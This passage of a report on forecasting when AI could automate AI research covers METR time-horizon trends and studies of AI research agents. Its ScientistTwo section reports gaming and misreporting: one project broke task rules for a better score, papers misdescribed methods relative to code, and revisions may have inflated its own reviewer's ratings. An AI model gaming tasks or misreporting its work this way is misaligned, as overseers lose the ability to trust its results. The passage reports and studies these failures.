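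The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on the curve METR fits. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten its usual S-shaped curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR found that other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the best public models, their horizons would be about eight and three hours instead of 12 and 1.5.

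METR replaced these measurements on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published results from a task set with far longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work-week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, so the latest horizons depend partly on judgments about how long people would need.

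Going from 16 hours in March to 40 in November is 1.3 doublings, or one about every six months. This is poor evidence of a slowdown from METR's faster trend, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and "about a work-week" is a rough number.

### Converting lengths into dates

The number of doublings between a current horizon h and a required length L is:

doublings = log₂(L / h)

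Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait. METR (2026) introduced its 228 tasks in January as Time Horizon 1.1, with a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023. Starting from 16 hours in mid-March 2026, the 50% horizon would reach each length on these dates:

| Length | Doublings | Every doubling takes 131 days | Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last | Each doubling is 10% longer than the last |
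|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one work-month) | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| 1,000 hours (six work-months) | 6.0 | May 2028 | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one work-year) | 7.0 | September 2028 | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| 20,000 hours (ten work-years) | 10.3 | November 2029 | July 2028 | March 2032 |

If the length of project that AI can handle keeps doubling every 131 days, a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or about two and a half years. Two people who disagree by a factor of 100 about how long a project AI must handle can therefore still expect the same result within a few years of each other.

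The newer measurement gives similar dates. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon reaches a work-month in July 2027, six work-months in April 2028, a work-year in July 2028 and ten work-years in July 2029. The higher but later starting point barely changes the work-month date, and the faster doubling brings the ten-work-year date forward by four months.

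Forecasters who require 80% success have to start from a lower horizon. With 3.5 hours in mid-March 2026, the middle of METR's estimate for internal models, and the same 131 days, their requirements give later dates:

| Requirement at 80% success | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, 240 hours | 6.1 | May 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, 2,000 hours | 9.2 | June 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's earlier figure, 6,000 hours | 10.7 | January 2030 |
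| Lifland, 20,000 hours | 12.5 | September 2030 |

If Kokotajlo's work-year is treated as a 50% requirement, the date moves nine months earlier, to September 2028. Kokotajlo's April forecast for the automated coder was even earlier, in mid-2028, because the AI Futures Model allows progress to accelerate as AI does more of the work.

All these dates assume that the starting horizon is right, that the trend continues, and that an AI's success on METR's tasks carries over to the work in question. The starting horizon is quite uncertain. METR's range for the best public models is 5 to 61 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 15 months. ErnestScribbler found that if METR's human times were all too high or too low by about as much as individuals differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which would move every date by about five months.

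The doubling time could also change. Horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before, and Lifland and Jurkovic point out that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. But METR found that a constant doubling time fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Fithian found that the same multiple of human time can be much harder in one range than in another, which adds to the doubt because AI has yet to pass through most of the lengths in the table. A change in the doubling time matters most for the longest projects. In the first table, it shifts the date for a work-month by only three months, but the date for ten work-years by more than three and a half years.

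### Horizons on real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in actual research. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their models complete inside the companies. For comparison, Naam estimated those models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

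If Naam's ratios are right, a forecaster whose threshold is six months of real work would predict a date nearly two years too early by reading it directly off METR's trend. Lifland's factor of 20 was meant to correct for this kind of gap, and it was fairly accurate for a guess made in April 2025. Using 33 or 41 instead would delay the date by another three to five months.

The ratios may exaggerate how much harder real work is. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to repair METR's own software. If OpenAI and Google count the hours their own staff would need, much of the gap could come from staff knowing the work better. Naam also responds to objections that the index is a poor way to estimate horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

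Naam's evidence about growth is a bigger problem for these forecasts. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, the gap will keep widening and a fixed factor like Lifland's can't correct for it.

### Forecasts that do without a required length

In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa objects to relying so heavily on time horizons. The AI Futures Model has a setting for whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last. Kwa found that changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and he suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the right setting. This is a stronger objection than doubt about the required length,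 because getting the length wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the forecast by two and a half years at a constant doubling time, while this setting alone can shift it by 21.

Kwa's alternative drops the required length and predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate:

f = σ(v × (log C − log E))

Here f is the automated share, C is the effective compute of the best AI, and E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons, and v sets how quickly the automated share rises as AI improves. People still have to do the remaining tasks, so their work speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). Automating half the tasks makes research labour twice as productive, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as productive. Kwa's median date for passing 99% is in 2032.

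This approach also relies on guesses. Kwa's range for v implies that effective compute must grow by between about 4.5 and 67 times to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. But the date depends less on these guesses than the automated coder's date does on the horizon setting. Even fairly slow automation does not move the median past 2035 unless new improvements also become much harder to find.

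The lengths of real projects could still help forecasters estimate v. Kwa suggests, as one way to do this, guessing how tasks vary in length and comparing that with AI's time horizon. This requires the whole distribution of lengths, including how much work goes into the longest projects, rather than one decisive size.

The AI Futures Project has since moved in the same direction. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an AI would need to qualify as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If METR's tasks lack something that real coding requires, an AI could complete extremely long tasks of that kind and still not replace a company's engineers.

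The group now prefers to forecast from "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles (an uplift of 2 would grow to 3 and then to 5) and extend the trend until it reaches the uplift they would expect from an automated coder. That level is another threshold someone has to choose, but companies can already measure the speed of their own engineers, whereas nobody has timed enough people on year-long tasks to test a one-year horizon.

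Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their simple extrapolations use research taste, the speed-up that staff report, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but not the length of a project.

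## How far AI systems have got with whole research projects

By late 2026, AI systems could take a machine learning problem that people had chosen and turn it into a finished paper. They did best when they had working code to start from and a score to improve. When given only an open question, they handled the engineering but gave up on promising ideas too early, and experts rejected their papers.

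### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal.

OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean an AI that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Three working days, or 24 hours, is about a quarter of the length of the average project in the Stanford study. The automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028 would do more of the job and, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions.

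Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use AI agents. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents ran for less time than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the August figure is roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. This is not equivalent to three extra researchers, because an agent may finish an hour of human work in minutes, or run for hours and produce nothing useful.

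The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power by then. Its figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The success rate on tasks that researchers hand over to AI is more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

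METR's time horizons measure what an AI can do without that kind of help. If agents succeeded at 80% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 40% without an intervention. The unaided share was probably lower for tasks that take a few days, since OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the reported success rates too high or too low.

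Agents do most of their work in the "build" and "run" phases. In January, they mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they were writing more of it, giving much more technical help, and monitoring more training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments as attendance fell.

High-level planning still made up very little of the text that agents produced. That alone does not show that agents plan badly, because planning takes few words and the researchers Owen interviewed described it as quick. But OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so people do most of the "decide" phase.

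### Anthropic's directed projects

At Anthropic, agents have designed all the experiments in a project on whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one, though people chose the problem and decided how to score the answer. On Anthropic's scale, the stronger model scores 0% if it does no better than its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

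Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents reached 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing.

Two people working for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had ten times as long. Nobody knows how many hours people would have needed to reach 97%, or whether they would have reached it at all. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases.

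A later project had more success with larger models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models without making the models less capable. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the model's behaviour and the target, while human researchers closed 20%. The best fixes also worked on tests that Anthropic had withheld, and the methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large.

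AI can far outperform people when a program checks every attempt. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Anthropic also reports a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks that its staff gave Claude in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the outcomes. "Open-ended" means nobody had specified the problem clearly, and some of these tasks are quite far from research. In one, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally take a person two to three days.

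The longest human time in Anthropic's report is four years, an engineer's estimate of how long a person would need to make more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026. Four work-years is about 8,000 hours, or about ten hours per fix. If the fixes were largely independent, METR would treat them as many ten-hour tasks instead of one 8,000-hour task.

Anthropic tested research judgment more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a session in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude model, given a record of how the session had turned out, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's answer as better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the company's best in April 2026.

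Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these figures do not show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement between the two models is stronger evidence, since both faced the same moments. Even so, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, that the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". METR's test results were consistent with this.

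### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI's AI Scientist, first released in 2024, does more of the research process than the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It proposes ideas in a field the user chooses, searches for similar published work, runs experiments, and fills in a blank conference paper template section by section. The 2024 version needed people to supply working code, which it then modified.

Beel and colleagues found problems at every stage of that version's work. They gave the system two ideas and it proposed ten more. It classed all 12 as new, although at least four were known techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors.

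Some of the experiments that ran also produced nothing useful. One was supposed to test four values of a setting but used the first value throughout, and the system did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method appeared more accurate than the standard one, which was impossible because the new method could only save energy. The system wrote a paper about the result anyway. The seven papers had a median of five references.

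The seven papers took 25 hours of human work, or about 3.5 hours each, not counting installation. Beel and colleagues thought an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours to produce a paper of the same low quality.

The next version writes its own starting code. It tries many variants of an experiment and develops the most promising ones further. Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones.

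One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

The workshop's bar for acceptance was fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference that year, and specifically sought negative results, which the successful paper reported. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

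People did not edit the papers, but they selected the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, the code implemented it correctly, and the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have written the same three papers without this selection, but along with others and at a higher total cost. But a researcher also has to know which results are worth submitting and, as part of the "analyze" phase, check that the code does what the paper describes, and The AI Scientist had human help with both.

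Nobody has timed people on the same project. The closest comparison is the 103-hour average in the Stanford study, but its participants started with an assigned idea, whereas the AI Scientist generated its own.

A more recent system has contributed to a paper at a main conference, but with more human help. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how the system automated parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method. People thoroughly checked and edited the resulting paper before ALIFE, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a talk. The researchers present the paper as their own work, done with AI as a tool.

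### Improving on published papers

The best results for papers written without human intervention come from a system built at Google Cloud. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it problems from 107 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. For each problem, the system received the original code, datasets and performance metrics, and had to beat the published method and write a paper explaining how it did so.

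ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of the published method and generates ideas for fixing them. It tries the most novel ideas on part of the data, drops the poor ones, adjusts those that show promise, and runs the best on all the data. It then uses the results to generate another round of ideas. Once it has chosen the best new method, it removes parts one at a time to see which matter. Then it drafts a paper, gets comments from an AI reviewer, and runs more experiments in response.

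The system beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. On the problems from NeurIPS papers, a project took about two and a half days and cost $3,765.

Nine experienced researchers compared 33 of the AI papers with published human papers. On a scale where 3 means equal, the AI papers scored 3.0 overall. They did better on the choice of benchmarks and comparisons (3.5) and slightly worse on the soundness of the method (2.9). These scores suggest that the AI papers were about as good as an ordinary main-conference paper, although the 33 papers include only the problems on which ScientistTwo had succeeded.

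For the full set, Nam and colleagues relied on AI reviewers:

| Papers | Accepted by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|
| 86 by ScientistTwo | 72% |
| 38 human papers from NeurIPS 2025 | 76% |
| 64 human papers selected for ICML 2026 spotlights | 97% |

These ratings are weaker evidence than the human ones. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which AI reviewers scored fabricated papers high enough for acceptance, and another in which rewording a paper changed its score without changing what it reported. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. In Yamada and colleagues' test on ICLR papers from 2025, Sakana AI's automated reviewer accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected. The comparable rate for human reviewers, from a NeurIPS experiment, was 17%.

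Some of ScientistTwo's revisions may also have raised its own reviewer's ratings without improving the papers. On the problems from ICML papers, a second round of revision raised that reviewer's acceptance rate from 80% to 94%, but the Stanford reviewer, which the system had not used for revisions, accepted two fewer papers than after the first round. The first round had raised both reviewers' ratings, so some of the revisions probably improved the papers.

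Accuracy was another problem until Nam and colleagues added checks. In a version without them, 11 of 50 papers described a method that did not match the code, and one project broke the rules of the task to get a better score. With the checks, all 49 remaining papers passed the audit.

ScientistTwo did most of the "design", "build", "run", "analyze" and "communicate" work unaided. The original papers had already covered much of the "decide" phase, because they provided a problem on which progress was possible and a way to measure it. A researcher starting with the same material would probably need fewer hours than for an end-to-end project, but nobody has measured how many.

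### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents without giving them a published method or a score. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. An agent had to answer the question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original paper then reviewed the agent's.

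This avoids some problems with judging AI systems by whether a conference accepts their papers. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Acceptance also depends partly on luck, since about half of the papers NeurIPS accepts would be rejected if it reviewed them again. The company Intology got a paper by its AI system Zochi into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, but that doesn't show how often Zochi can produce a paper like it. People also helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the reply to reviewers.

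One of the two NeurIPS questions was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, further credits for experiments, and full web access.

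Both papers clearly failed. On the six-point NeurIPS scale, the personality paper scored 2 (reject) and the table paper scored 1 (strong reject). In the second project, the agent tested several signals inside the model, found none useful, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this reasoning "proof by example".

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the test, nine of the 11 researchers who answered a survey question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve, but this did not happen. The original authors also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

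People intervened three times. They fixed a fault in the software that ran the agents, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked for clearer writing. None of this helped with the research itself, so the agents did the "build" and "run" phases almost entirely unaided.

The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas did not work. The agent on the personality project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and spent most of its remaining time supporting a negative result. David Africa, an author of the personality paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

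Better feedback would probably not have solved this. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach, and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They were poor at the part of the "decide" phase that involves knowing when to continue and when to give up.

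Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent found a real dataset to test its ideas on, but it also spent the $3,000 in just over two days, leaving only a few hundred dollars of that for writing. The paper again made no new contribution.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and had co-authored the study. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop. But the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers, and the unsupported conclusion in the table paper is a serious flaw whatever answer a reviewer prefers.

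The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power than the agents did. Each agent had to answer only one question from a paper, so the time spent on the whole paper would overstate the length of the agent's task. Kirgis and colleagues say the questions take people weeks. They doubt that more time would have helped the agents, since the agents did not use all the time they had.

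### Why the two tests disagree

ScientistTwo also used Claude Opus 4.8, alongside Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and had roughly the same budget. Most of the difference between papers that matched published work and papers that experts rejected therefore cannot be due to the model.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. ScientistTwo started with a method that already worked and could measure every new idea against it, while the agents answering open questions had to decide for themselves what evidence would be convincing. ScientistTwo could also stop without a paper when it failed to beat the original method, as it did on 21 problems. The other agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

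The software was different too. Kirgis and colleagues used general-purpose agents and told them to explore, but the agents ignored this. ScientistTwo's software forces it to test several ideas, use what it learned from the failures, and return to untried ideas. An agent built this way might do better on open questions without a better model. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their software after early trials, but its changes did not fix the main problems.

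The study could not test Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The results therefore describe the models the study could use in mid-2026, not the best that existed.

### Letting AI choose the question

Few systems choose their own research question from scratch. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which AI did so, then carried out experiments on a laptop, wrote a paper and revised it. The procedure produced 77 candidate questions across nine fields related to society. Other AI models evaluated the five final papers, so it is unclear whether experts would have found the questions worth asking.

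Outside machine learning, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an AI system that worked on computational physics for six days without scientific help from people. It searched about 11,000 papers and wrote a manuscript with three candidate findings. People had chosen the field and supplied background knowledge and a set of checks, which could show that the numbers were consistent but not that the findings were true.

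### Human time for the same work

| Project | What people supplied | What the AI did | Human time for the same work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Tasks, direction and frequent corrections | Mainly code, runs and technical help | Up to a few days | Success rates rising, often with human help |
| Anthropic's supervision project | Problem and scoring | Designed and ran every experiment | About 80 hours for a much lower score | 97%, compared with 23% for people |
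| AI Scientist, tested by Beel and colleagues | Topic, code and two ideas | More ideas, experiments and papers | 10 to 40 hours (estimate) | Likely rejection at reputable conferences |
| AI Scientist, tested by Yamada and colleagues | Workshop theme and selection of outputs | Ideas, code, experiments and papers | Unknown | One of three papers good enough for a workshop |
| ScientistTwo | Published problem, code and measures | Ideas, code, experiments and papers | Unknown | Equal to published papers in a human comparison |
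| Agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues | Research question | Hypotheses, code, experiments and papers | Weeks | Both papers rejected |

None of these cases shows an AI completing a research project that is known to take a person several hundred hours. ScientistTwo may have done so, but its projects have no human baseline. Researchers could create one by giving people the same papers and code and measuring how long they take to beat the published methods.

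## Whether passing the threshold would mean AI research is automated

An AI that could handle tasks of N hours on METR's tests would probably still need people to choose research questions and recognise good answers. But it could speed up research a great deal. AI appears to have done so at Anthropic already, with time horizons much shorter than a typical project.

### Passing tests and satisfying people

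The second premise treats a research project as a long version of the tasks METR measures. Those tasks come with full instructions and a program that scores the result. A researcher often starts with a vague question, relies on months of earlier conversations and failed runs, and has to convince other people that the answer is right. METR cites this difference as one reason an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job. It also found that AI did worse on its messier tasks.

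METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human judgment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, such as writing a function that cuts up text without breaking an emoji. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average per task. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, roughly what its one-hour time horizon would suggest. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions as a maintainer would and found that none was ready to use.

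Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, a third of the time a typical job took from scratch. The sample is also small, so an AI with a true success rate of almost a fifth could fail 15 times in a row.

A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), covered five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, so METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. METR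 does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had a single attempt and could not respond to comments.

A gap of this size would not change a forecast much if it stayed constant. Suppose human judgment lowers a 50% chance of success to 25% and the success curve keeps the slope used earlier (a β of 0.86). The 50% time horizon would then be about 3.6 times shorter, which would delay a forecast by eight months if horizons double every 131 days. A widening gap would matter more. The maintainers' approval rate rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this could be chance, and the difference fell to four points when METR counted only the leading models.

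A badly chosen experiment can waste weeks, far longer than the minutes it takes to fix missing documentation. AI still seems weak at the judgment needed to avoid such experiments. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November 2026 update had to design new tests of AI ability, a small piece of machine learning research, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

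### Work that is easy to check

AI can handle much longer tasks when it can check its own progress. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looks at software work that is easy and cheap to check and needs few new ideas. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that by March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such work.

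That was about 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, by contrast, Greenblatt thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than METR's. Applied to the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, these ratios give:

| Kind of task | Compared with METR's tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software work that needs few new ideas | About 20 times as long | 240 hours |
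| METR's tasks | The same | 12 hours |
| Random tasks inside AI companies | Two to three times shorter | 4 to 6 hours |

The same model could therefore be past the threshold on one kind of work and far short of it on another. In Naam's comparison, results on company tasks trailed those on METR's tasks by even more at 80% success.

Greenblatt thinks horizons are far shorter at 90% reliability than at 50%. For the end of 2026, when the 50% horizon on easily checked work might be years or decades, Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon to be closer to hours or days than to months.

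An AI can get far on these tasks because it can write many tests and keep changing its program until more of them pass. A bad decision does little lasting harm, since the next round of tests will usually expose it. Companies can also train models more easily on such tasks, because a program can grade the answers. Greenblatt thinks being able to check its own work helps an AI more than this training does. On tasks where only the company can check the answer, AI does not do much better than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

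### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, consists of work like this. The AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. It can run the original, read the documentation and try its own version on example tests. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden so that an AI cannot pass by storing a list of correct outputs. A program counts as solved only if the AI's version passes every test.

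Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours. The best AI versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they narrowly miss the benchmark's standard, but they work for practical purposes. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) had already presented a preliminary result as evidence that AI could do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

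The Stanford average of 103 hours and the CoDaS estimate of 296 hours both fall within the estimated 80 to 680 hours a person would need to rebuild gotree. AI may therefore have already completed a task as long as some research projects, although nobody has timed a person doing this. Gotree's code is public, so the models may have seen it in training. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, since AI rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some that it apparently had.

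A bigger problem for the second premise is that the task is unusual. The AI can learn from the original program exactly what every command should do, while a researcher has nothing similar to check an answer against. In the discussion below *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher says that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative than hoped, and that models could already do part of it before it was finished. According to another reply, most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. If so, the longer a benchmark task is, the less it may resemble real work of the same length.

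### Whether the skill carries over

Rebuilding a large program still requires some of the skills that research does. The AI has to work out a structure for the whole program, keep track of what is missing and fix its own mistakes. On one of the largest programs, an AI worked for 19 days without human help. These skills have improved quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes MirrorCode's creators as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

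Greenblatt argues that horizons could grow even faster once an AI can reliably notice and fix its mistakes. Such an AI could keep working until a task is done, so its tasks would have no natural length limit and each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the last. Greenblatt thinks this has already begun for easily checked software. The same could happen later in research if AI learns to recognise a bad experiment as readily as a failed test.

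Greenblatt's trials suggest that this hadn't happened by early 2026. Greenblatt wrote software to coordinate AI agents and had them work on two easily checked software projects, each of which would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a machine learning research task, the same setup made between a few days' and slightly over a week's progress.

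The research task was also easy to check, so the difference must have another cause. Greenblatt found that the agents were poor at coming up with ideas and choosing which to investigate, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The task may have been harder than most, because it involved improving something that people had already optimised well.

Greenblatt also tried to automate several small AI safety projects. The agents managed relatively straightforward pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but their poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. Greenblatt often got around it by having them do a project much more thoroughly than a person would, including a lot of low-value work, which is practical when experiments need few resources.

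The second premise is therefore most plausible for projects with a clear measure of success, like those in which ScientistTwo improved on published methods. A long time horizon on METR's tasks is much weaker evidence that AI could do a project that starts with an open question.

### Research taste

An AI that could complete any project it was given might still be unable to choose the right ones, which the third premise does not account for. A company that can finish a hundred projects still has to decide which hundred to do and which results to build on. People who work on AI call the skill of making these choices well research taste.

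AI Futures Project separates it from coding in its forecasting model. In the December 2025 version, automation happens in three stages:

1. **Coding.** AI takes over more of the programming until it becomes an automated coder.
2. **Research taste.** AI gets better at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher and can do all of the company's AI research.
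3. **Self-improvement.** AI continues the research without people, and may or may not speed up further.

The length of the second stage depends partly on how good AI's taste already is when the first stage ends. The company may need little extra time if taste and coding improve together, but if taste lags far behind, the company could have AI that codes extremely well and still depend on people for ideas.

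Taste matters so much in the model because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and one in ten produces a useful result. AI coders that could prepare 1,000 experiments a month would not add to the ten useful results, because the company could still run only 100. An AI that chose experiments well enough to make one in five useful would double the useful results to 20. In the model, further improvements in coding therefore help less and less once computing power runs short.

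AI could also get more research out of the same computing power. Greenblatt expects it to be good at writing faster versions of experiments that people have specified precisely. Lifland, who helped build the model, suggests that a company with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer large experiments. Neither would remove the limit completely. For example, testing a change that affects a full-scale training run may take another expensive run.

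Greenblatt thinks AI companies do little research that is easy and cheap to check and needs few new ideas. Building internal tools often comes close to meeting these conditions, as do prompting experiments when a good, cheap benchmark exists. An AI that excelled only at this work would speed up research moderately, until the company ran into another obstacle. Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, nearly double the earlier estimate of 15% but still low for someone who believed that AI could already do months or years of easily checked work.

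Forecasters disagree about how quickly taste will improve. Greenblatt thinks that in areas where companies do little specialised training, taste comes largely from pretraining, and that pretraining advances two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. On that basis, in spring 2026, matching the best human researchers seemed at least several years away. The AI Futures group later forecast that AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's researchers in 2027, which implies much faster progress.

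### Projects larger than a paper

An AI that can do individual paper-sized projects might not be able to plan an effort as large as pretraining a new model, notice when two parts of that effort conflict, or change direction when early results are poor.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report introduced the idea of a horizon, argues in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that this may be less of an obstacle than it seems. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several programmers, because each step depends on the one before, but they can split a month of work fairly easily and nearly always split a project that takes years. An AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size. Some copies would manage the project by dividing the work and keeping records, while others did the parts.

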